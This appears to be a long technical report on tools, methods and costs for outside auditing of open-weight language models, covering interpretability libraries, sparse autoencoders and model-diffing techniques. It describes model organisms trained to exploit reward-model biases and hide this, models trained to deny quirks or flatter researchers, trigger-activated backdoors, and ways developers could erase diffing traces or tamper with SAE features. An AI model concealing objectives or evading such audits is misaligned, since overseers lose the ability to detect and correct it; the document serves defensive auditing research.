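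The libraries themselves have bugs, and TransformerLens' developers describe several in its change log, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some numbers during training, stayed on when people were only running a model, so the same prompt could give different activations each time if the model had a nonzero dropout setting. With one Qwen model, the library started the prompt with a marker that the model treated as the end of a turn, so the model wrote nothing. For a Baidu model, the developers found that their reconstruction of the attention step changed the logits by up to 13.6. An error of that size in a single logit changes the token's odds by a factor of about 800,000. The developers fixed all three bugs. Lin also found wrong outputs in other libraries while checking interp-engine against them.

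An auditor can catch many such errors in a few minutes. Running the same prompt twice with sampling turned off should give nearly identical activations, and adding a steering vector of zeros should change nothing. The logit lens at the last layer should reproduce the model's actual prediction. The output should also match what plain Hugging Face code gives for the same prompt. These checks catch a program that reads the wrong numbers, but they don't show that the auditor chose a sensible layer.

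### How long new architectures wait

Larson admits that support for new models in TransformerLens "lagged behind the field". Version 2 launched with support for about two dozen model families, and version 3.0 with support for 48 architectures. Meta released Llama 4, a mixture-of-experts model, in April 2025, but TransformerLens didn't get an adapter for it until the summer of 2026. The same batch of adapters included one for MiniMax-M2, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model from October 2025. A coding agent, Claude Fable 5, helped write that batch, so the waits may get shorter.

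A model can have an adapter before anyone has tested the full model. The developers checked the new mixture-of-experts adapters on tiny copies, often with random weights, which are enough to show that the library reproduces Hugging Face's output. They marked the real Qwen and MiniMax models as still needing verification on larger hardware. For at least some of these models, the library also lets the auditor read the combined output of a block of experts, but not each expert's contribution. Steering and the logit lens still work because they need only the vectors between layers. An audit of which experts handle a sensitive topic would need extra code.

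NNsight lags less because it can wrap any PyTorch model, provided the user finds the right names and the machine can hold the weights. The UK institute built vLLM-Lens partly because other tools did not support the biggest models, could not spread one across several servers or were extremely slow. It ran three lie-detection probes (simple classifiers that read activations) over 371 conversations on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on 16 H100s. At $2.95 per H100 an hour, that costs about $3.50, excluding the time to load the model.

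Developers keep releasing new model designs. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) points to a roundup of ten open-weight architecture releases in October 2026 alone. Some recent models replace most of their ordinary attention layers with kinds that need less compute, and TransformerLens treats these newer layers as closed boxes in at least one model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo Hybrid. An outside group that wants to audit a model in the first weeks after its release should expect to use NNsight or plain hooks and do its own checking.

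### Do the libraries lower the skill barrier?

The TransformerLens documentation describes the field as easy to enter and points beginners to free tutorials with exercises and solutions. With these libraries, someone who can write basic Python can record an activation in an afternoon, and coding agents make the programming easier still. NNsight provides instructions for these agents, and Lin expects most people to use interp-engine through one.

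However, nobody seems to have published a controlled study of whether these libraries help newcomers find things in a model that they would otherwise miss. Larson announced a user survey in April 2026, but a survey of existing users would leave out people who gave up. The testimonials on the Manifund page come mostly from people already working in the field. Callum McDougall, who wrote a well-known interpretability course, called TransformerLens invaluable for making it. Nanda, who created the library, also praised it and disclosed his conflict of interest. This is decent evidence that the library helps researchers and students, but weaker evidence that it helps people audit an unfamiliar model.

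AuditBench better shows what is still hard, because its agent could call every tool without writing code. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the raw output of white-box tools was "too long and noisy for agents to use directly". Their SAE tool ran 50 prompts and listed the 50 most active features at every token. If the prompts average 20 tokens, that is 50,000 entries to read. The researchers kept only the tokens whose features shared a theme, as judged by a language model. For the logit lens, they kept only tokens where the middle layer's prediction differed enough from the final one. They also tried to filter the output of activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

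They developed these filters on 12 models whose hidden behaviours they knew, judging each version of a tool by whether its output pointed to the right answer. An outsider can reuse the filters, but they may suit Llama 3.3 70B better than other models, and adjusting them properly requires another set of model organisms. Someone also has to understand what the tool has found. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested whether the model would cheat.

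## Sparse autoencoders: what they cost and who supplies them

The SAE that produced this clue was a free download from Goodfire, which built it for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. It also works on fine-tuned copies of that model, but anyone auditing an unrelated model has to find an existing SAE for it or train one.

### How an SAE works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature coefficients $f$, and the decoder turns those coefficients back into an approximation of the activation, $\hat h$:

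$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In Goodfire's SAE, $h$ has 8,192 numbers and $f$ has 65,536. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions. The function $\sigma$ sets most coefficients to zero. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways of doing this. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients for each token. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature during training and drops any coefficient below it.

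Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which for a JumpReLU SAE is

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second counts the nonzero coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Without that penalty, an SAE with eight times as many features as inputs could copy every activation perfectly without helping a reader understand any of them. The penalty forces the SAE to describe each activation using few features, so training favours directions that are useful across many texts, such as those representing a topic or a language. A TopK SAE doesn't need the penalty because $k$ already fixes the count. Goodfire's SAE has about 121 active features per token.

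The training loss of a sparse autoencoder has no term for meaning, so its features are labelled after training. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a typical method. For each feature, they give a language model ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't, and ask what the first ten have in common. One label that a small Google model wrote for Neuronpedia is "release of versions and dates".

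An SAE never reconstructs a model's activations exactly. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that Goodfire's SAEs capture only a fraction of the model's computation, partly because Goodfire trained them on a limited set of texts. The model may therefore have a concept even if an auditor finds no feature for it.

### From features to a hypothesis

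An SAE audit starts with a few hundred prompts. The auditor runs them through the suspect model, records the activations at the SAE's layer and passes them through the encoder. At 121 features per token, a 200-token reply produces about 24,000 nonzero coefficients, so the auditor has to rank them somehow. One option is to pick a token that occurs in every conversation, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and add up each feature's coefficient there over all the prompts $p$:

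$$s_i = \sum_p f_i(h_p)$$

The auditor then reads the labels of the 20 or so features with the highest totals and the passages that activate those features. Many will be uninformative, because features that respond to the chat format are active in every conversation.

Comparing two sets of prompts removes most features unrelated to the behaviour being studied. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) does this by subtracting a feature's average coefficient on ordinary examples from its average on examples that show the behaviour. In a simpler case, the team examined a Qwen model that had switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. They ranked the features active on the bad reply, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it, after which the model answered in English. But anyone could see that fault without an SAE. An auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't yet know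 which examples show it, so they have to start by ranking active features without a comparison.

The ranking yields only guesses, which the auditor tests by chatting with the model. Suppose a feature about discouraging people from seeing doctors ranks high. The auditor could ask the suspect model and the original model about chest pain a hundred times each, and count how often each recommends a doctor.

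### What an off-the-shelf SAE found in the open replication

The open copy of Anthropic's auditing-game model, released in December 2025, is a good test of this procedure because interrogation and indirect prompting had already failed on it. Sheshadri and colleagues built it in three stages, first training Llama 3.3 70B on the invented documents from the original game.

To make the model act on the biases, the researchers sampled six replies to each of a set of public chat prompts. For four of the six, they told the model to maximise its reward and had it plan how to exploit the biases. A classifier counted the biases that each reply exploited. Training then pushed the model towards the two highest-scoring replies and away from the two lowest, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). When they instead trained the model only to imitate high-scoring replies, it didn't learn to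 exploit biases missing from those examples. The last stage used DPO again to teach concealment.

The researchers then tried Goodfire's SAE, whose training text did not include the invented documents. They added up each feature's coefficients on the assistant token across the prompts from their DPO data and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these, feature 30277, was active where the model exploited a bias, for example by putting a country's population in brackets, adding needless decimal places, recommending films, encouraging people to vote or forcing answers into compare-and-contrast lists. It was also active where the invented documents mentioned the Oxford study and where they described the biases.

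Those habits have little in common apart from their origin, so a single feature that covers them suggests that the model had connected them internally. An auditor would want to find this feature but might not recognise it. When the researchers ran the original Llama on ordinary chats, the feature activated mainly on technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, and also on passages about machine learning. An auditor who read only a label based on those chats would probably have moved on to the next feature. The suspect model's own replies provided a better clue, because the feature activated on one oddity after another.

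The researchers also knew what they had planted when they picked this feature out of the 20. They ran no auditing game and say they are unsure whether the discovery would have helped a team that didn't know the answer. As a control, such a team would at least need to feed the same odd replies to the original Llama. If feature 30277 is just as active there, it is responding to the text and is weak evidence about the suspect model's training. Even if the feature were less active there, the team would know only that several odd habits shared a cause. The link to reward models came from the invented documents, which an outsider would not have.

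In Anthropic's tests on the original model, SAEs trained on generic text didn't help the agents. A public SAE is still worth trying on a suspect model because running one takes little compute, but nobody has shown that a blind team could find this objective with one.

### What it costs to train one

Suppose an auditor wants to train a new SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, with 65,536 features and a billion tokens of training text. The auditor can stop each run of the model after that layer. The table's estimates are based on 125 trillion operations a second on an H100, an eighth of the card's peak. This is well below the 40 percent assumed earlier for plain inference, because research code that records activations is often slow.

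| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the activations | 1 billion × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 16 TB |
| Running 50 of the 80 layers | 2 × 70 billion × 50/80 × 1 billion = 8.75 × 10¹⁹ operations | 194 GPU-hours |
| Training the SAE | 6 × 1.07 billion parameters × 1 billion = 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations | 14 GPU-hours |
| Labelling the features | 65,536 × 3,000 tokens | 200 million tokens |

At the late-November price of $2.95 an hour, the 208 GPU-hours cost about $600. Well-tuned software running at 40 percent of peak would bring this below $200. Labelling the features with a small language model adds $20 to $200, at prices between 10 cents and a dollar per million tokens. This assumes 20 passages of 128 tokens per feature, plus instructions.

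Most of the money goes on running Llama. The auditor can avoid storing 16 TB of activations by training the SAE on them as Llama produces them, but must then run Llama again for every new attempt. With the activations on disk, a second attempt with a different $\lambda$ takes 14 GPU-hours instead of 208. First attempts often go wrong, so the disks are probably worth buying.

Published training runs suggest that these assumptions are reasonable. McDougall and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 50,000 steps, each with 4,096 activations. The penalty therefore reached full strength only after 205 million tokens, so a billion tokens is a sensible order of magnitude for the whole run. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* describes a hobby-scale run that trained an SAE for one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model on about 50 million tokens, in roughly four hours on an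 RTX 4090 gaming card. If the four hours include running the model, the card achieved about a fifth of its peak speed, so the assumed eighth looks slightly pessimistic. Renting the newer RTX 5090 for four hours would cost under three dollars.

Covering every layer makes training the SAEs take more compute than running the model, because one pass through the model supplies activations for all layers but each layer needs its own SAE. For all 80 layers of Llama, the same assumptions give 311 GPU-hours to run the model and 1,145 to train the SAEs, or about $4,300 in total. A smaller suite by one individual, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, covers all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model with 110 million tokens of coding text per layer. By the same arithmetic, that would take about 53 GPU-hours, or $155.

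Memory can be a tighter limit than compute when someone trains several SAEs at once. Vicentino (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B Full-Stack TopK SAEs*, fitted 11 onto one 96 GB GPU by storing numbers at lower precision and giving each SAE fewer features, which reduced their quality somewhat. A Goodfire post by chanind-goodfire, *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, reports that low-precision training can fit an SAE with over a million features on a single GPU, although the tests used only one layer from each of two small models.

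The big suites require far more storage and training. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2, according to Endigest's summary of the company's announcement. That is around 6,700 times the storage in the table, and as many parameters as 900 SAEs of the size priced there.

### Which models have a public SAE

Most of the large public suites of sparse autoencoders come from a few organisations. In 2024, DeepMind released its first, Gemma Scope, for the Gemma 2 models. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai released *Llama Scope* (2024), along with the training code.

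| Suite | Maker | Models | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | OpenMOSS, Fudan University | Llama 3.1 8B | All, with 256 SAEs |
| Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B | Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 50 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | All |
| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | All |

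Smaller groups and individuals fill some of the gaps. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) released SAEs for the chat versions of three small Qwen3 models and complained that open SAEs were still scarce. Neuronpedia's catalogue lists SAEs by individual researchers for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

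Nobody seems to have released an SAE for Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon's Ergo, which are among the strongest open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December and Ergo 177 days behind. In October, Neuronpedia's catalogue had no SAE release for any Kimi model, for Z.ai's GLM models, or for DeepSeek V4. Size alone doesn't explain this, since a collection on Hugging Face includes a Goodfire SAE for layer 37 of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

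An outsider could in principle make an SAE for K3.1 Pro. Running a billion tokens through half of the model's layers takes about 10²⁰ operations, only slightly more than the Llama job, because 104 billion parameters are active per token. The auditor would have to rent eight B300s, at about $85 an hour for all eight. If together they ran ten times as fast as the H100 assumed above, the job would take about a day and cost around $2,000. This excludes training the SAE, failed attempts, and getting recording software to run on a model of that size, which may well be the hardest part.

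Jiang and colleagues offer a cheaper workaround for models without an SAE. They fed different models' replies to Llama 3.3 70B, which has an SAE from Goodfire, and compared which features the replies activated. This showed, for instance, that xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. Having a language model compare the replies directly cost two to eight times as much. They also found that maths prompts in a certain format made Tulu 3, an open model, write "I hope it is correct". However, this is a black-box method for the audited model, because Llama processes only the text of its replies, so it won't detect a goal that leaves no trace in them.

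### Relying on the supplier

Google made the SAEs for Gemma, and Alibaba made those for Qwen, so an auditor who uses them relies on a tool built by the company being audited. There is no sign that either company has tampered with its SAEs, but a developer with something to hide could delete a few features or give them harmless-sounding labels.

Released SAEs can also lack features for innocent reasons. McGrath and colleagues removed potentially harmful features before release, along with "dead" features that were never active. The removals came to about 3.5 percent of the SAE for Llama 3.3 70B and about 30 percent of the one for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which appeared in the chat data Goodfire used for training. An auditor who suspects a model of helping criminals would want these features most, and Goodfire invited safety researchers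 to request the full version by email. Jiang and colleagues could find labels for only 61,521 of the larger SAE's 65,536 features, leaving 6 percent unlabeled.

Alibaba trained Qwen-Scope on its own pretraining data, and Google trained its suite on text from the same distribution as Gemma's training data. This choice of text could help an auditor, as it did in Anthropic's original game, but outsiders don't have the text and so can't reproduce either suite.

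Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models, which have not been fine-tuned into assistants. A behavior that arises during fine-tuning may have no feature of its own in an SAE trained on a base model. According to Qwen's model card, using these SAEs on the fine-tuned versions is reasonable in most situations. McDougall and colleagues were more careful and continued training each Gemma SAE on the chat model's replies, which takes less work than training a new one because most features carry over. An outside auditor could do the same with a public SAE and a suspect model's replies.

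Google's CC BY 4.0 licence allows almost any use of Gemma Scope 2 with credit, and Vicentino's Apache 2.0 licence is similarly permissive. But Qwen's card forbids using the tools to interfere with the model's capabilities for anything other than scientific research, or to spread content that violates "socialist core values". Permission ends automatically if a user breaks these rules, and the project's owner has the final say on what they mean. A civil-society group investigating political censorship in a Qwen model should get legal advice before publishing.

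Suppliers can also change their plans. Goodfire retired its SAE demo and API in February 2026, according to a notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. By then Neuronpedia had added its own labels and an API for the Llama 3.3 70B SAE, and anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them. In November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. A deal could make one of the few independent suppliers part of a company whose open-weight models outsiders may want to audit. Neuronpedia lists Anthropic among its funders.

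### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test a downloaded SAE without the supplier's help. The most direct test replaces $h$ with $\hat h$ while the model runs and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. They can also look for passages where the reconstruction error is unusually large. If a supplier deleted a feature after training, the error should rise on passages that used to activate it, but the error will also be large on any subject the SAE never learned properly.

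Labels are easy to replace and fairly easy to test. McDougall and colleagues give a language model a feature's label and a shuffled set of passages, and have it identify the passages that activate the feature. If it can't, the label is wrong or too vague. In these tests, less frequently active features tended to be slightly easier to interpret, but a very rare feature may leave too few examples to label it. Neuronpedia's page for the example above draws on 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens, so a feature active once in a million tokens might appear there once or not at all. An auditor looking for a rare trigger needs to collect more text on the suspected subject.

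None of these tests can show that an SAE is free of problems. According to the model card for *REINS-SAE*, a set of academic SAEs for two small Qwen models, good reconstruction doesn't establish what any feature means. McDougall and colleagues write that researchers have not yet agreed on a reliable measure of quality. An auditor's most useful check is probably to run the SAE on a model organism built from the same base model and see whether it reveals the planted behaviour.

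An auditor who trains a new SAE no longer depends on a supplier, but has to choose the training text, and a poor choice can make the SAE worse. The maker of the Qwen3.8 suite trained its SAEs on 50 million tokens of code and then on another 60 million. The extra training made them worse on text in which the model reasons before answering, where the loss on the maker's reconstruction measure grew from 8.5 to 16 percent. An SAE for an audit should therefore be trained on the kind of conversations in which the auditor expects to find the behaviour, including the suspect model's own replies.

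SAEs may also turn out to be unnecessary. Researchers adopted them because a model's individual neurons, the units inside each layer, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field misread this evidence, and that people can now understand most neurons directly in models with up to trillions of parameters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues support this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) with tests of whether short descriptions can predict when a neuron will be active. Both works come from Goodfire, and Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis.

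If it holds up, an auditor could skip SAE training and would need only descriptions of the neurons. Llama 3.3 70B has 28,672 neurons in each of its 80 layers, or 2.3 million in all. At 3,000 tokens per neuron and the prices assumed above, describing all of them would cost between $700 and $7,000, and describing a single layer less than $100.

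## Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself

A sparse autoencoder has features for everything a model represents, and the auditor has to pick the suspicious ones out of tens of thousands. Model diffing narrows the search by comparing the model with an earlier version, so the auditor can ignore whatever the two share. The auditor assumes that this earlier version, called the trusted base, is free of the behaviour they are looking for. If the model is a fine-tuned copy of a popular open-weight model, the auditor can usually download the base for free.

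### The Activation Difference Lens

The cheapest way to compare two models' activations is the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), the method behind the diffing toolkit described earlier. For each of the first five token positions $j$, it averages the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations over $n$ = 10,000 random texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

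These averages can contain more than noise, even though the texts have nothing to do with the behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows that a model fine-tuned on one narrow subject carries a trace of that subject even while it processes the first words of an unrelated text.

The software turns each average into words with the logit lens and a related method called Patchscope. Patchscope gives the model a prompt in which several words are each followed by an arrow and the same word again. It then puts a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ into the prompt's last token, and the model tends to continue the pattern by writing the word that the vector most resembles. Depending on the model, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 words were related to the fine-tuning subject.

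The auditor can also steer the model with $\bar\delta_j$. One test model had been trained only on sequences of numbers, yet it had acquired a preference for cats. Its Patchscope words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

Running 50,000 tokens through each of two 70-billion-parameter models takes 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations in total. At the slow speed assumed for SAE training, that is about two GPU-minutes and costs about nine cents. Loading the weights will probably take longer. Holding both models in memory at 16 bits requires four H100s, but the auditor can run one model at a time on two H100s, save five vectors from each and subtract, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. If the fine-tuning is a LoRA adapter, the auditor can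 load the base model once and switch the adapter on and off. Steering and follow-up questions take more time, but an hour with both models loaded on four H100s still costs about $11.

The researchers tested ADL on 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as wrong instructions for baking cakes. Six had learned to give dangerous advice about medicine, extreme sports or investing, six played a game in which they hid a word, and one was the cat lover. An agent running on GPT-5 received the decoded words and the steered replies, and could then send five prompts to both models. It found the broad objective for 91 percent of the organisms. The best agent that could only prompt the models found it for 39 percent, with 50 prompts. Without any prompts, the ADL agent found it for 82 percent.

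Finding the "broad objective" is a fairly low standard, however, because it requires only a grade of at least 2 out of 5, which an agent could earn on a false-fact model by naming the topic without identifying any false facts. The ADL agent scored 4 or more on 30 percent of the organisms, and the prompting agent did so on 1 percent.

The trace looks like a form of overfitting. The training examples all share a subject, so the model can lower its training loss by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned models' activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training data, but two of the three models tested this way got better at predicting ordinary text.

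This suggests that developers can easily remove the trace by mixing unrelated text into the training data. The researchers added ordinary web text to sets of 40,000 training documents, and as few as 4,000 extra texts weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 extra texts, a 1:1 mix, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. The models also learned the false facts less well, though this was a serious problem only for the Llama model. A developer could therefore defeat ADL deliberately with little effort, or do so by accident.

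Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Tuning for a specialist field left an intermediate trace. A clear ADL reading is therefore a good starting point for investigation, but a blank one provides almost no information about a broadly trained model.

### Crosscoders

ADL averages over random text, so it picks up changes that are present nearly all the time. To find a change that appears only on certain subjects, an auditor can use a crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Both read the same text, and the crosscoder describes each pair of activations with a single list of coefficients $f_i$ but gives every feature two directions, one for each model:

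$$h^{\text{base}} \approx b^{\text{base}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{tuned}} \approx b^{\text{tuned}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{tuned}}$$

If a feature helps to describe only the fine-tuned model, its base direction should shrink towards zero during training. The auditor can therefore rank features by

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert}$$

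which is about 0.5 for a shared feature and close to 1 for one that only the fine-tuned model has. After that, the work is the same as with an SAE: reading the passages that activate the top features, and steering with them.

In early crosscoders this ranking was often wrong. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced the problem in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* to the penalty that kept the coefficients sparse, which also penalised the length of the directions. If a concept was present but weaker in the base model, the penalty could shrink its base direction to zero. The crosscoder could also describe a shared concept with one feature in the fine-tuned model and other features in the base model, which made the concept look new.

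The check finds the multiple of the feature's contribution to the fine-tuned model that best fits the base model's activations, then divides it by the multiple that best fits the fine-tuned model's activations. A ratio near zero means the feature is new, and a ratio near one means both models have it. On Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the older crosscoder, which uses the penalty, found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the check. A crosscoder that drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text largely avoided the problem. Its chat-only features included one for users stating something false, one for questions about the model's own feelings, and several for different reasons to refuse.

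Even the improved crosscoder missed a lot. Minder and colleagues inserted its features into the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Doing this closed 59 percent of the gap between the two models' predictions over whole replies. Inserting what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more, so a hidden behaviour could easily be in the part of the activations that an auditor never reads.

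Narrow fine-tuning causes a further difficulty. A crosscoder can use only a limited number of features at a time, and a small, rare change does little for its reconstruction score, so features common to both models take up the places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80 percent of the features for differences and add a term to the training loss:

$$L_\Delta = \left\lVert (h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{i \in \text{reserved}} f_i\,(d_i^{\text{tuned}} - d_i^{\text{base}}) \right\rVert^2$$

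The reserved features now have to account for the difference between the models. To make that difference larger, the researchers also had each model reply to 100,000 general prompts, then ran both models on all the replies.

The new version found a feature that controlled the planted behaviour in all ten model organisms tested, which had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. The better of two older designs did so in six. In a comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, every reserved feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't find a false difference.

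The people who got these results already knew what they were looking for. In a separate test, the researchers gave a language model only the top passages and a few steered replies, without the answer. It did about as well as the ADL agent on false facts and bad advice, and worse on the cat lover. The researchers also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text by default, which an outsider usually couldn't do. Leaving it out made little difference in the two cases they checked.

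Training the crosscoder took about 200 million tokens, 4,000 times as many as ADL. For a 70-billion-parameter pair, running every layer of both models on that much text would take about 124 GPU-hours under the earlier assumptions. But the crosscoder uses only the middle layer, so each run can stop there, which halves the time. Training the crosscoder adds about four hours, for a total of about 66 GPU-hours, or $195, plus the cost of generating the replies. Since the two methods give similar results on known organisms, it makes sense to try ADL first and train a crosscoder if ADL finds nothing or the suspected behaviour is rare.

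Comparing models that differ in many ways produces a lot of material to examine. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a released version that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. They trained small networks on about 380 million tokens to imitate how the computation inside each layer had changed. These networks had 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, and only about 8 percent of a sample of the features were clearly related to reasoning. Most of the others in the sample concerned general language, mathematics, science or code.

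The researchers traced one habit, writing "wait" and similar hesitation words, to about 5,600 features. Removing these features more than halved the length of the replies without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks. But the researchers had picked that habit in advance. Someone looking for an unknown habit would have to search about 229,000 features.

### Reading the weights alone

An auditor can skip activations and subtract one model's weights from the other's. For a matrix that has changed from $W_{\text{base}}$ to $W_{\text{tuned}}$, singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the change into simple components:

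$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each component responds to one input direction $v_i$ and adds to the output along one direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$, and the components are ordered from strongest to weakest. With standard approximate algorithms, finding the top 20 components of every matrix in a 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly as much arithmetic as running the model over 100 tokens, so an ordinary computer will spend most of the time reading the model's files.

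*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* tries this on the AuditBench models, which learned a behaviour and then learned to deny it. In many of the matrices, one component was much stronger than the rest. The researchers guessed that it held the behaviour and that the weaker ones held the denial. They kept only the strongest component and asked the resulting model about its quirks.

One of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. With its full adapter, the worst flaw it reported in itself was hedging too much. With the reduced adapter, it reported that it might be too agreeable to people with certain professional credentials. In the full test, GPT-5 read the replies to 15 prompts like the one that produced these answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

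The method succeeded 85 to 98 percent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents, but only 18 to 38 percent of the time on models that had learned it from example conversations, which was no better than ordinary prompting. One likely reason is that the conversation-trained models had little ability to report their own behaviour, so removing their denial wasn't enough to make them confess. Even before any training in denial, they confessed only 10.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the document-trained models.

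The method also depends on the model having a single hidden behaviour. On a version of the auditing-game model with 52 biases, the strongest component alone revealed nothing. With three components, the agent named three of the biases and suggested that reward models were behind them. This result is modest, but it points to the root cause that players of the original game had to find. An outsider would have to try several cut-offs for how many components to keep, without knowing which was right.

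The components can also be used to detect unusual text. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the top 20 from two matrices in each layer and record how strongly ordinary text activates each one. They then flag any text whose activations fall outside the usual range. They tested this on backdoored models, which drop their safety rules when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, the method caught at least 93 percent of the replies to prompts with the trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1 percent. In the ninth it caught 67 percent, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also occur in ordinary text. The method is useful for someone who runs the model as a service, since an attacker eventually has to type the trigger, but it doesn't help an auditor whose test prompts never contain the trigger.

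The same researchers also tried the method on released models that nobody had tampered with. They ran a million chat transcripts through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had a language model summarise the transcripts that activated each component most and least. If the transcripts average 500 tokens, this costs about $46 per model. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's components and for only one or two in each of the other models. On 50 suitable prompts, Qwen then used emoji in half of its replies, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. Qwen was also the only model with components for political text, mostly essays in Chinese.

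OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could check the components against it. Political content made up between 1.7 and 3.7 percent of the fine-tuning data they sampled, but no component reflected it. They suggest that this content may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

In October 2026, a method called TRACE took on a narrower task, which is to tell whether someone has fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, fine-tune reference copies of the trusted base themselves. Some learn to comply with harmful requests, some learn to refuse them, and some learn only harmless tasks. The average weight change of the first group is $\mu_H$, and the two other groups together give $\mu_N$. TRACE then finds the mixture of these that best matches the suspect model's weight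 change and reports the harmful share:

$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_H\,\mu_H + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s = \frac{\gamma_H}{\gamma_H + \gamma_N}$$

Auditors don't have to run the suspect model. The table gives the probability that a bad model scores higher than a good one, averaged over four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Random guessing would give 0.5. The last column shows results for Zhong and Raghunathan's method, adapted to analyze the matrices that had changed in these models instead of the ones it normally analyzes.

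| Models to tell apart | TRACE | SVD components |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless, with data like the references' | 0.911 | 0.586 |
| Trained to comply with or refuse the same prompts | 0.988 | 0.566 |
| As above, with harmful data from another collection | 1.000 | 0.613 |
| As above, with entirely new data | 1.000 | 0.661 |
| Backdoored and clean | 0.232 | 0.456 |
| Backdoored and clean, after adding backdoored references | 0.721 | 0.443 |

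The second row is the most convincing, because the prompts were the same for both models in each pair and only the replies differed. TRACE is also sensitive enough to have separated the models almost perfectly when just 5 percent of the training examples were harmful.

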